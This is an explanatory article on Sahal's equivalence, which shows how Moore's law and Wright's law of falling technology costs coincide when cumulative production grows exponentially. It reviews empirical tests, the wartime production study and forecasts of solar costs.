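# Sahal's equivalence: how Moore's law and Wright's law coincide

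## What did Sahal show, and how do the two laws become one?

Sahal's equivalence is a mathematical relation between two rules about how technologies get cheaper. Under Moore's law, in its general form, the cost of a product falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed out that the two laws describe the same curve whenever total production grows exponentially. Forecasters still use both laws. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), for example, compares three Wright's-law models of solar costs with one Moore's-law model.

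Both laws concern unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, though studies often have to use its price instead. Cumulative production, or experience, is the total number of units produced up to a given date. Unlike production per year, it can never fall.

### Wright's airplanes and Moore's chips

In 1936, Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published graphs of what airplanes cost to build. As Mishina describes in *Learning by New Experiences*, they plotted cost, or one of its components, against the airplane's number in the production sequence. The curves dropped steeply and then flattened, and on logarithmic scales they looked like straight lines. Wright had little data, with one series covering fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) recounts his best-known finding, that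 each doubling of production cut the labour time for a further airplane by 20 percent. Material costs responded much less to experience, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019).

A straight line on two logarithmic scales is a power law. With y for unit cost and x for cumulative production,

y = C·x^(−w)

where C is a constant and w, the Wright exponent, is the steepness of the line. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−w), whatever the starting point. The learning rate is the share that disappears with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−w), the definition in *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017). An exponent of 0.32 gives Wright's 20 percent, and an exponent of 1 gives 50 percent. When Mishina fitted the curve to labour hours on the B-17 bomber he got 0.472, or 27.9 percent. Engineers often quote the share that remains instead, which is a standing source of confusion: the "80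 percent" curve in GAO's *Unit Formulation*, from the US government's audit office, is one with a learning rate of 20 percent.

Sources differ on what Wright's cost variable was. Mishina says he estimated the cost of the Nth airplane, while GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation* links his name to the average cost of all units so far. The difference matters little here. If the average follows a power law with an exponent w below 1, then after the first few units the cost of the next one is (1 − w) times that average, so the line for unit cost is lower on the graph but has the same slope.

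Gordon Moore's observation was at first about how many components a chip should carry to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spread the fixed costs, but past a certain number too many chips came out faulty. In 1965, when he was research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, Moore drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* relates. The number of components that minimized the cost of each had been doubling every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50 and extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970, a drop of 37 percent a year.

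Later writers kept the exponential and dropped the chips. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, state Moore's law for any technology as

y = B·exp(−mt)

where t is time in years, B is the cost at time zero and m is the yearly logarithmic rate of decline, the amount by which the natural logarithm of cost drops each year. For slow declines m is nearly the ordinary percentage: 0.05 means 4.9 percent a year. For fast ones they separate, and Moore's 37 percent corresponds to an m of 0.46. Logarithmic rates are worth the trouble because they add up from year to year, and because one can divide one by another, which is all that Sahal's result requires.

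### Eliminating time

Suppose that cumulative production also grows exponentially, at a yearly logarithmic rate g:

x = A·exp(gt)

Here A is cumulative production at time zero. Anyone who knows x can now work out the date. Taking logarithms gives ln x = ln A + gt, and therefore

t = (1/g)·ln(x/A)

Putting this expression for t into Moore's law gives

y = B·exp(−(m/g)·ln(x/A)) = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

and gathering the constants into C = B·A^(m/g) leaves

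y = C·x^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g, and time no longer appears in it. Each year the logarithm of cost falls by m and the logarithm of experience rises by g, so a log-log plot of cost against experience has slope −m/g. Nagy and colleagues make this substitution and credit it to Sahal. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, say he was the first to point it out and call w = m/g Sahal's identity.

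The algebra also works in other directions. If Wright's law holds and experience grows exponentially, cost becomes C·A^(−w)·exp(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. If Wright's law and Moore's law both hold, experience must grow exponentially at the rate m/w. So any two of the three statements (cost falls exponentially, experience grows exponentially, cost is a power of experience) imply the third. Therefore, if a product's cumulative production is clearly not growing exponentially, Moore's law and Wright's law cannot both hold exactly for that product.

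Lafond and colleagues show that the result still holds when costs fluctuate, as real costs do. They rewrite Wright's law in yearly changes, so that the logarithm of cost changes by −w times the change in the logarithm of experience, plus a random shock. If the logarithm of experience grows by exactly g every year, the first term is always −wg. The logarithm of cost then has a steady downward drift with random shocks, which is also their version of Moore's law.

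Costs do not always fall over time. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990. Because cumulative production never shrinks, neither Moore's law with a constant positive m nor Wright's law with a constant positive w fits the costs in those last twenty years.

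An invented product makes the identity concrete. Its cumulative production doubles every year and its unit cost halves every two years.

| Year | Made during the year | Cumulative production | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | $100.00 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | $70.71 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | $50.00 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 8,000 | $35.36 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 16,000 | $25.00 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 32,000 | $17.68 |
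| 6 | 32,000 | 64,000 | $12.50 |

Halving every two years means m = 0.693/2 = 0.347, and doubling every year means g = 0.693. Their ratio is w = 0.5, which gives a learning rate of 29.3 percent. We can check this against the last row, where cumulative production has grown 64-fold. Since 64^(−0.5) is one eighth, $100 falls to $12.50.

An analyst who had only the years and the costs would report that cost fell 29.3 percent a year, while one who had only cumulative production and the costs would report a fall of 29.3 percent per doubling. The two percentages match because cumulative production doubles every year in this example. If it had doubled every two years, with the same costs in the same years, w would have been 1 and the learning rate 50 percent. A product can therefore have a high learning rate because its cost fell quickly or because its cumulative production grew slowly.

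### The early years and the missing ones

In the table, yearly production doubles along with cumulative production. That holds generally once growth has gone on for long enough. Let yearly production be q₀·exp(gt), and let x₀ be the number of units already made at time zero. Adding up production gives

x = (q₀/g)·exp(gt) + (x₀ − q₀/g)

The first term grows at the rate g while the bracket stays constant, so the first term eventually becomes much larger. How soon depends on g and on the starting stock. If a product starts from nothing and its yearly production grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.10, its experience grows at 0.25 a year after five years, 0.16 after ten and 0.105 after thirty. During that period the two laws do not coincide. If cost falls at a steady yearly rate, the Wright plot is too shallow at first and steepens later. If Wright's law holds exactly, cost falls fastest just after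 launch, when experience doubles quickly.

Adding up production also smooths it. Lafond and colleagues calculate that if production grows at an average rate g with random fluctuations, the variance of experience growth is roughly the variance of production growth multiplied by the hyperbolic tangent of g/2. For g = 0.10 the multiplier is about 0.05, so swings of ten percentage points in the growth of yearly output shrink to about two points in the growth of experience, and fairly erratic production can still yield a cumulative total that looks like a clean exponential.

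A more practical problem is that records rarely go back to the first unit. Leaving out early production makes experience appear to grow too fast, which makes the estimate of w too small. Suppose the records of the invented product begin in year 1. An analyst who adds up only recorded output gets 1,000 units for year 1 and 3,000 for year 2, when the true totals are 2,000 and 4,000. Experience seems to triple while cost falls by 29.3 percent, so the estimated exponent for that year is 0.32 instead of 0.5. By year 6 the recorded total is 63,000, close to the true 64,000, but the exponent measured from year 1 to year 6 is still only 0.42.

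One way to estimate the missing stock is to divide first-year production by the yearly growth rate (the ordinary percentage rate, not the logarithmic one). Lafond and colleagues take this method from research on the accumulated value of R&D spending, where it is common; few studies of experience curves use it. It assumes that production had always grown at that rate. Each earlier year's output is then smaller by the same factor, and the infinite series of earlier outputs adds up to first-year output divided by the growth rate. For the invented product, which grew 100 percent a year, the estimate is 1,000 divided by 1, or 1,000 units, exactly the number missing from the records.

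When production grows slowly, the correction for output before the first recorded year can outweigh the recorded data. Milk is the extreme case in the data of Lafond and colleagues, who measure its performance instead of its cost. Its production grew by about 0.8 percent a year, so the formula puts its earlier output at about 125 times that of the first recorded year. The estimated exponent is 2.6, an 83 percent improvement per doubling of cumulative output, but a doubling takes most of a century. They applied the correction to every product but conceded that the method is largely untested. The choice of correction hardly matters after a few years for a fast-growing product, but the estimate of w for a slow-growing one depends partly on a guess about its earlier output.

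### Sahal's larger aim

Sahal wanted to explain experience curves as well as connect the two laws. In the abstract of *A Theory of Progress Functions*, whose title uses an older name for these curves, he offers a theory of their shape, slope and stability. He argues that they are isomorphic to the Pareto distribution, meaning that the two have the same mathematical form, and proposes one probabilistic and one deterministic mechanism that could produce them.

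A Pareto distribution is one in which the share of items larger than some size x falls as a power of x. Large incomes and city sizes are the familiar examples. Two exponentials are enough to generate it. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a version due to Reed and Hughes, in which groups grow exponentially and each faces a constant risk of dying out. Let every group start at size 1 and reach exp(bt) at age t, and let the share of groups that survive to age t be exp(−at). A group gets past size x only if it survives to age (1/b)·ln x. The share that manages this is

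exp(−(a/b)·ln x) = x^(−a/b)

This is the earlier derivation with different letters. The death rate a replaces the rate of cost decline, the growth rate b replaces the growth rate of experience, and age is eliminated. If groups double every year and half of them die out every two years, the exponent is 0.5, as in the table. Such arguments are appealing, according to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), because exponentials arise naturally in many processes, so a power law that looks surprising can have an ordinary origin.

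Sahal's algebra produces Wright's law, a straight line on logarithmic scales, without any model of how people or factories learn. The line doesn't by itself require a theory of learning, although such theories exist. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the power law from a learner who keeps meeting new situations, many of them rare. In a uniform environment, the same model yields an exponential.

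The derivation works equally well in both directions, so it doesn't show that Wright's law is merely a consequence of Moore's. Nagy and colleagues present it as a simple explanation of Wright's law in terms of Moore's, but if production drives cost down and happens to grow exponentially, costs will also fall exponentially over time, and time will look like the cause. Wright himself was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, judges that only one of his three explanations clearly involves learning. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that people have often read the relationship as causal and used it to justify public support for young industries. That policy depends on production itself lowering costs, but w = m/g holds whether or not it does.

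## Does the equivalence hold in real cost data?

Real costs fluctuate and real production grows unevenly, so the algebra can't show how closely Moore's law and Wright's law agree for an actual product. Nagy and colleagues ran the first large test. They collected yearly figures on 62 technologies, from industrial chemicals and computer memory to beer, in series lasting between 10 and 39 years. They included a technology only if it had at least ten consecutive years of data on both production and cost (or price), in a unit whose meaning stayed the same throughout. They set few other conditions because they needed a large sample to distinguish between the laws.

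### Hindcasting six laws

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tested four other laws besides Moore's and Wright's. A lagged version of Wright's law leaves the current year's output out of cumulative production. Goddard's law makes cost a power of yearly production, on the theory that costs fall because operations get bigger. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's law combines yearly and cumulative production, and Nordhaus's law combines cumulative production and time.

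Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting, which means applying a forecasting rule to past data as if the later data were unknown. They picked a past year, fitted each law by least squares to the data before it, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They repeated this with other starting years. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and the forecast cost.

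Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but was ruled out early because its forecast errors were large and inconsistent, a sign of overfitting. Sahal's equivalence helps explain the overfitting. When experience grows exponentially, its logarithm rises linearly with time, so a regression that includes both can barely separate their effects.

The analysis of the other five laws used 37,745 errors. A simple average would mislead, because errors grow with the length of the forecast and overlapping forecasts share data. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a mixed-effects model, in which each law has an average error line and each technology departs from that line by a random amount. For a forecast h years ahead, the line is

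expected √|error| = a + b·h

The whole model has 16 free parameters, where a separate line for every law and technology would have needed 620.

All five laws had an intercept a between 0.16 and 0.19 and a slope b between 0.024 and 0.028. With middling values of 0.175 and 0.025, the expected root error at ten years is about 0.42. Squaring this gives an error of 0.18 in the base-10 logarithm of cost, so a typical ten-year forecast was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The same calculation gives about 10 percent after one year and nearly a factor of three after twenty. The growth rate of 2.5 percent a year in the paper's abstract refers to the root error, and the error in cost grows much faster than that at long horizons.

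Wright's law forecast slightly better than the others. Goddard's was significantly worse at short horizons. The errors of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's law grew significantly faster over time than Wright's, probably because of its extra parameter. Moore's errors also grew faster than Wright's, but the difference was borderline significant at the 5 percent level. These differences were small, and the choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast.

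The respectable performance of Goddard's law is only weak evidence that economies of scale matter, though Nagy and colleagues took it as a sign that they do. Once growth is steady, yearly production rises at the same rate g as cumulative production, so Sahal's substitution turns Moore's law into Goddard's as easily as into Wright's. We should therefore expect the three laws to perform about equally well whether time, cumulative production or yearly production drives cost.

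### Comparing w with m/g

They also checked Sahal's identity directly. For each technology they estimated m from cost against time, g from cumulative production against time, and w from cost against cumulative production. When they plotted the fitted w against m/g, the points clustered tightly along the line w = m/g. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, although the exponential fits ranged from very good to rather poor.

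The clustering in this plot is good evidence that experience grew almost exponentially, but poor evidence that cost obeyed either law. If the logarithm of experience had risen by exactly g every year, a graph of log cost against log experience would be the graph of log cost against time with its horizontal axis rescaled. The fitted slope would then be −m/g however cost behaved. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that their database had too few technologies whose production did not grow exponentially to separate the two laws.

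### Forecasts from yearly changes

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison using the model of yearly changes described earlier. The older regressions treat a high cost as a temporary departure from a fixed line, while the newer model treats shocks as permanent and starts each forecast from the latest cost. The researchers switched models partly because about half the technologies, fitted the old way, showed a warning sign of spurious regression, in which two series seem related only because both have trends.

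*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treated Moore's law as a random walk with a steady drift and applied this model to 53 technologies. Lafond and colleagues started from this work but dropped DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown, leaving 51 technologies.

The advantage of the model is that it predicts how large the errors should be. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from n yearly changes and looks h years ahead. In the simplest version, with independent shocks of variance K², the variance of the error under Moore's law is

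K²·(h + h²/n)

The first term comes from the h shocks still to happen. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which the forecaster repeats every year. Under Wright's law the variance is

σ²·(h + F²/P)

Here σ² is the variance of the shocks around Wright's law, F is the total growth in the logarithm of experience over the forecast period, and P is the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the estimation years. If experience grows by g every year, then F = hg and P = ng², so F²/P is h²/n. The shocks also have the same variance under both laws, because a constant growth rate accounts for none of the ups and downs in cost, so the two laws have the same forecast error variance.

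Lafond and colleagues usually estimated the trend from only five yearly changes. At a horizon of ten years, the forecast variance is then 10 + 20 = 30 times the variance of a yearly shock, and two thirds of it comes from not knowing the trend. The standard error is about 5.5 times a typical yearly shock. With forty yearly changes, it falls to 3.5 times. For most products, a longer record would improve a forecast far more than switching between Moore's law and Wright's law.

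In Wright's formula, irregular growth in experience makes P larger than ng², which reduces the error. If Wright's law is correct, its forecasts do best relative to Moore's when production has been erratic, because the effect of experience is easier to measure when its growth rate varies.

### Why erratic output gives smooth experience

Experience rarely grows that erratically, because of the smoothing described earlier. Suppose production has been growing by 10.5 percent a year for a long time, and then a recession leaves one year's output 30 percent below trend. Output falls by 23 percent from the year before, but cumulative production still rises by 7.4 percent instead of the usual 10.5 percent, because one year's output is small compared with the total already produced.

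Magnesium is an extreme case in the data because its output soared and collapsed. The standard deviation of yearly log growth was 0.63 for production and 0.21 for cumulative production. The hyperbolic-tangent formula predicts about 0.16 for the latter. Some gap is unsurprising with swings this large. In *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production*, Zadourian and Klümper (2017) calculated the volatility without the approximation behind the formula and found that the formula is accurate only when shocks to production are small. With moderate shocks, cumulative production is more volatile than the formula predicts.

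This smoothing is the main reason Sahal's identity holds in real data. The table shows estimates by Lafond and colleagues for four of the technologies they studied, with all signs positive. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers.

| Technology | Years of data | m | g | Fitted w | m/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.849 | 0.856 |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.680 | 0.703 |
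| Photovoltaics | 41 | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.380 | 0.381 |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.071 | 0.106 |

For the first three technologies, dividing m by g gives nearly the same exponent as fitting Wright's law directly, even though transistors got cheaper four times as fast as solar modules. The two methods match badly for wind turbines. Sahal's identity implies that turbine cost fell 7 percent with each doubling of experience, while the direct fit gives 5 percent.

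The mismatch comes from a few years of very rapid expansion. Experience with wind turbines grew at an average rate of g = 0.357, with a standard deviation of s = 0.337. Least squares gives the most weight to the years of fastest growth. If cost had fallen no faster in those years than in others, the fitted exponent would be m/g multiplied by g²/(g² + s²), or about 0.056. The actual exponent is only slightly higher, at 0.071, so turbine costs hardly responded to year-to-year changes in the pace of expansion. The fitted exponents for polystyrene (0.163, against 0.285) and laser diodes (0.270, against 0.356) are also below m/g, and experience grew unevenly for both.

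The two laws also had very similar forecast errors. When Moore's law overestimated a cost, Wright's law usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts at those horizons. For photovoltaics, the two central forecasts are almost identical because w·g is 0.1209 and m is 0.1213.

### Known production, published curves and prices

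Wright's law achieved its small lead using the true future production, which the researchers supplied in both studies but no real forecaster has. Moore's law needed only the date. To forecast the cost in 2035 with Wright's law, a forecaster must first predict production up to 2035, and will make errors there too. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) describes earlier forecasts that missed partly because forecasters assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50 percent a year, would continue. Lafond and colleagues concluded that if experience keeps growing exponentially, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate.

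The main contrary result also comes from Alberth. According to Lafond and colleagues, the version of his study published in 2008 found Wright's law vastly superior to a time trend. The working paper covers 12 technologies and measures forecast horizons in doublings of cumulative production, each of which typically took two to six years. It has up to 130 forecasts for one doubling ahead, but only four technologies supplied any for six doublings. The errors centred on zero on a logarithmic scale, which is good evidence that Wright's law had no systematic bias for these products. A sample of 12 is weaker evidence on whether Wright's law beats Moore's law than the near-ties among 62 and 51 technologies, many of which come from the same database.

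Alberth noticed that cost forecasts with no bias in logarithms are too optimistic, on average, in dollars. For example, if a forecast is $100 and the actual cost is equally likely to be $50 or $200, the logarithmic errors cancel, but the average cost is $125.

The way technologies were selected for these datasets is a more serious worry. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their data, which come from experience curves that other researchers had already published. Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. People tend to draw experience curves for products that succeeded. Lafond and colleagues also kept only technologies with significant improvement and growing production. Alberth chose technologies still in their growth phase and conceded that all of them had had some success. The exponential growth in production is therefore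 partly a result of selection, and the near-tie between the laws may not extend to products that stagnate or fail.

Many of the series also record prices. Alberth recounts a pattern that the Boston Consulting Group described, in which producers keep the price of a new product high while their costs fall, until competition forces the price down suddenly. They may also sell below cost at first to create a market. Sahal's identity holds equally for prices, since it requires only a trend. But an exponent fitted to prices reflects changes in profit margins as well as costs, so it can be a poor guide to how much production costs fell.

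### The solar forecast for 2020

Hindcasts use data that the researchers already had, but Nagy and colleagues also published a forecast, using Moore's law and solar data from 1977 to 2009. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range reflects the expected size of the error, not a confidence interval.

Household solar costs in 2020 varied too much between countries for one figure to represent them. In sunny Australia, the cost had fallen to 6.9 cents, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's (IRENA's) *Falling Costs Drive Strong Demand for Australia’s Residential Solar PV*. In the United States, it was still above 10 cents without subsidies. *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems*, from the US government energy laboratory NLR, reports that residential systems were 93 percent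 of the way to a 10-cent target at the start of 2020. In 2019, costs for homes and businesses together ranged from 6.3 to 26.5 cents, according to IRENA data reported in PV Tech's *Wave of research bolsters case of renewable investments in post-COVID era* (2020).

Large solar plants allow a cleaner comparison. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of industrial-scale solar at about two thirds of the residential cost, so their forecast for large plants would be 4 cents, with a range of roughly 2 to 8. IRENA's *Power Generation Costs 2020 Summary* gives a global average of 5.7 cents for new utility-scale plants in 2020. The forecast was somewhat too low, but by less than its expected error. One likely reason is that solar costs had risen above their long-run trend by 2009. The method extrapolated the trend line, so the forecast began with a sharp one-year drop. Lafond and colleagues avoid such a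 drop by starting from the latest cost.

Solar may be unusual in this respect. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) used both Wright's law and Moore's law to forecast the costs of six energy technologies as if from various past years, then compared the forecasts with costs in 2019. The two laws did better overall than panels of experts, but every method underestimated how far costs would fall for almost all the technologies.

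## Which law should be trusted when production growth changes?

The choice between the two laws hardly matters while growth is steady, but it matters a great deal once growth changes. Cumulative production of the hypothetical product in the first table doubled every year, while its unit cost halved every two years. If demand levels off after year 6 and the factory keeps making 32,000 units a year, cumulative production grows sixfold over the next ten years, from 64,000 to 384,000 units. Under Wright's law, with w = 0.5, the unit cost falls from $12.50 to $5.10. Under Moore's law, it keeps halving every two years and reaches $0.39.

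When growth speeds up, the two laws disagree in the opposite direction. If a subsidy doubled the growth rate of cumulative production, the logarithm of cost would fall twice as fast under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. A government deciding whether to pay for the subsidy needs to know which law is right, but it can't determine this from the first six years of data.

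### Many mixtures fit the same history

Both laws may be partly right. Costs can fall because producers gain experience, and also because of exogenous progress, the decline that would occur with the passage of time whatever the amount produced. A model with both effects is

y = C·exp(−ht)·x^(−b)

where h is the yearly rate of exogenous progress and b is the true learning effect. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, cost falls at the rate

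m = h + b·g

Moore's law is the case b = 0 and Wright's law is the case h = 0. When production grows steadily, we can measure m and g, but this gives only one equation for the two unknowns, b and h. The invented product has m = 0.347 and g = 0.693, and all three mixtures below fit its history perfectly.

| h | b | Yearly fall in cost so far | Yearly fall if g doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 29.3% | 50.0% |
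| 0.173 | 0.25 | 29.3% | 40.5% |
| 0.347 | 0 | 29.3% | 29.3% |

Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what this means for experience curves. An analyst who fits cost to cumulative production alone gets the ratio m/g. Dividing the previous equation by g gives

m/g = b + h/g

so the fitted exponent is too high by h/g whenever there is any exogenous progress. For a given h, the error is largest when production grows slowly. Milk's exponent of 2.6, for instance, could come entirely from performance that improved by 2 percent a year while cumulative output grew by less than 1 percent.

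Adding time to the regression works badly when cumulative output follows a smooth trend. Nordhaus tried it on productivity in American business from 1948 to 2007. With cumulative output alone, the exponent was 0.278. Adding time raised it to 2.149, a 77 percent improvement per doubling of cumulative output. Since productivity actually grew by about 1 percent a year, the higher estimate makes sense only if technology would otherwise have got worse by roughly 7 percent a year. He then fitted 34 separate industries with and without a time trend, and the correlation between the two sets of exponents was 0.009.

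### Lower prices also raise production

Causation can also run from cost to production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Nordhaus adds this to the model by assuming that price falls at the same rate as cost. Demand rises by ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price, and it also grows at a rate z for other reasons, such as rising incomes and population. Production then grows at

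g = z + ε·m

Combining this with m = h + b·g gives

m = (h + bz)/(1 − εb)

g = (z + εh)/(1 − εb)

and the fitted exponent is

m/g = (h + bz)/(z + εh)

The solution requires εb to be below 1. Otherwise, each price cut would increase production enough to cause a larger price cut, leading to runaway growth.

In Nordhaus's numerical example, exogenous progress lowers cost by 1 percent a year (h = 0.01), demand would grow by 4 percent a year at constant prices (z = 0.04), and ε is 1. Production has no effect on cost, so b = 0. Output grows by 5 percent a year, including one percentage point due to the falling price. The fitted exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13 percent. The log-log plot is a straight line even though there is no learning from production. If b is instead 0.25, the fitted exponent is 0.4, and the learning rate appears to be 24 percent when it is actually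 16 percent.

In the extreme case, a product has no learning and its demand doesn't grow on its own (b and z are both zero). The fitted exponent is then 1/ε, so the "learning curve" measures only how buyers respond to price.

If an energy model treats exogenous progress as learning, it will tend to build too much of a technology too early, which can be expensive. Many energy models choose technologies by their total cost over time, and in a model with learning, each unit built today makes all later units cheaper. Nordhaus calculated that if a model assumes a learning exponent of 0.2 when all progress is exogenous, the full cost of an extra unit looks 39 to 51 percent lower than it is, at a discount rate of 5 percent.

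However, his argument doesn't show that learning is absent. Separating the two effects requires a case where production changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost.

### War production as a natural experiment

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and battlefield needs largely determined what the armed forces ordered. Price was one of the official criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but the criteria of March 1942 left it out and put speed of delivery first. This limits reverse causality, since low cost was rarely the reason for a large order.

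Production also rose, levelled off and fell within a few years, so experience did not follow a smooth exponential. Output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling anyway, which suggests that cumulative production mattered more than the current rate of output.

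The researchers assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series on the labour hours needed to build particular aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, many of them from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third consists of price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. Their main regression is the mixed model in monthly changes:

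change in ln(cost) = −h − b·(change in ln(experience))

The constant measures the cost decline that happens every month regardless of how fast experience grows, and b measures the extra decline in months when experience grows quickly. The 523 products have only two cost figures each, so the comparison is between products whose experience grew by different amounts.

| Data | b, no time trend | b, with time trend | h per month | Share of decline due to time |
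|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.253 | 0.217 | 0.022 | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.098 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.189 | 0.106 | 0.004 | 54% |

Adding a time trend lowered the exponent in all three datasets, as Nordhaus's argument predicts, but it did not fall to zero in any of them. The shares in the last column average about half, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer concluded that experience and exogenous progress contributed roughly equally. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), has the same conclusion. Current output had almost no effect once the regression included the other two variables.

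The middle row of the earlier table shows the case of an even split. Cost then falls by 40.5 percent a year instead of 29.3 percent when the growth of experience doubles, so a subsidy would work, but less well than Wright's law alone implies.

However, the split between time and experience would change with growth. In the mixed model, the share due to time is h/(h + b·g), which rises when experience grows more slowly. With the contract-price estimates, halving the growth of experience would raise that share from about half to about two thirds. It is therefore better to reuse the estimates of h and b than the 50 percent share, though these estimates also varied widely. The labour-hours estimate of h amounts to 23 percent a year, against about 5 percent in the other two datasets. One likely reason is that factories were adding machinery, which cuts labour hours by more than it cuts total cost.

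### How firm is the wartime result?

The main results held under several changes to the method. The researchers replaced the time trend with a separate effect for each period, used lagged experience, and controlled for commodity prices and for total war production. They also let old experience lose its value, which slightly increased the share due to time.

The contract-price results are the weakest. With both variables in the regression, neither coefficient was statistically significant. When the researchers gave each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate. The same change made no difference to the labour-hours results.

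It is also uncertain how much the country had produced before the war. The correction described earlier assumes exponential growth, so the researchers used historical statistics for broad categories instead. They estimated that manufacturers had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, and assumed that each aircraft model began with prior experience equal to about a fifth of its wartime output. For trucks, the *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021) puts earlier production at twice the wartime total. Other assumptions often increased the role of time, but raising time's share above about 70 percent required implausible figures for prior output.

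Statistical methods cannot fix some problems. Efficient firms could expect more orders, so demand was not completely independent of cost. The researchers had no monthly figures on research and development for each product, and research spending grew quickly during the war. If research lowered costs, the estimated effects of experience and time may each include part of its effect. The coefficient b includes the effect of anything that grows with a product's cumulative output, including research, and not just what workers learn on the job.

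Individual products also differed a great deal. In his study of the B-17 bomber, Mishina found that productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled production down, and he rejected cumulative production as the cause of the bomber's falling costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find this pattern in their wider data. Their result may also apply poorly to technologies whose designs keep changing, because wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs.

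### Progress without production

Some researchers think time is the more reliable predictor even when production is not growing exponentially. Lafond and colleagues summarize two studies that support this view. Funk and Magee (2015) found that technologies can improve substantially before much production experience has accumulated. Magee and colleagues (2016) found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience had not grown exponentially. Costs in those fields therefore did not follow the experience curve.

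Funk and Magee's evidence is a problem for any theory in which production alone causes progress. It is less of a problem for the mixed model, where h covers improvements made in the laboratory. The second study tests Wright's law less directly, because Magee and colleagues measured experience by yearly patent output instead of cumulative production. Research may also depend on production indirectly. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen argued that firms with growing output have a reason to spend more on research because they expect to sell more in future.

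In support of Wright's law, Nagy and colleagues cite long-run trends in information technology, where progress has been faster than exponential. Wright's law can produce an accelerating decline in costs if production growth also accelerates, while Moore's law with a constant m can't. But exogenous progress that sped up over time would fit the trends just as well, so they don't settle which law to trust.

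Wright's law also has a practical argument in its favor. Moore's law forecasts costs from the date alone, so its forecast is the same whether a government subsidizes a technology or bans it. Lafond and colleagues point out that forecasters can use Wright's law to compare such policies if experience really does lower costs. The wartime study is some of the better evidence that it does.

### When solar growth slows

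Solar power may soon provide a test of the two laws. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that if solar and wind kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Growth must therefore slow before then, and once it does, the two laws will predict different costs.

If the historical trend continues, as under Moore's law, their median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour. They produced this figure with an experience-curve model in which deployment grows by 30 percent a year, which is equivalent to Moore's law by Sahal's identity. Under Wright's law, with deployment slowing along plausible paths to a low-carbon energy system, the median is $12 to $15, or 50 to 90 percent higher. They regard this difference as small compared with the uncertainty in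 either forecast.

For wind, the choice of law has little effect on the forecast of about $43 in 2050. Turbines have become cheaper, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen with time or experience in decades. These costs set a floor of about $35 under both laws.

Baumgärtner and Farmer use Moore's law for their main forecast because it is simpler, and call the best method "an open question". They cite the wartime study as showing that experience and an exponential trend have roughly the same predictive power. But that study divided past cost declines between the two and did not compare forecasts.

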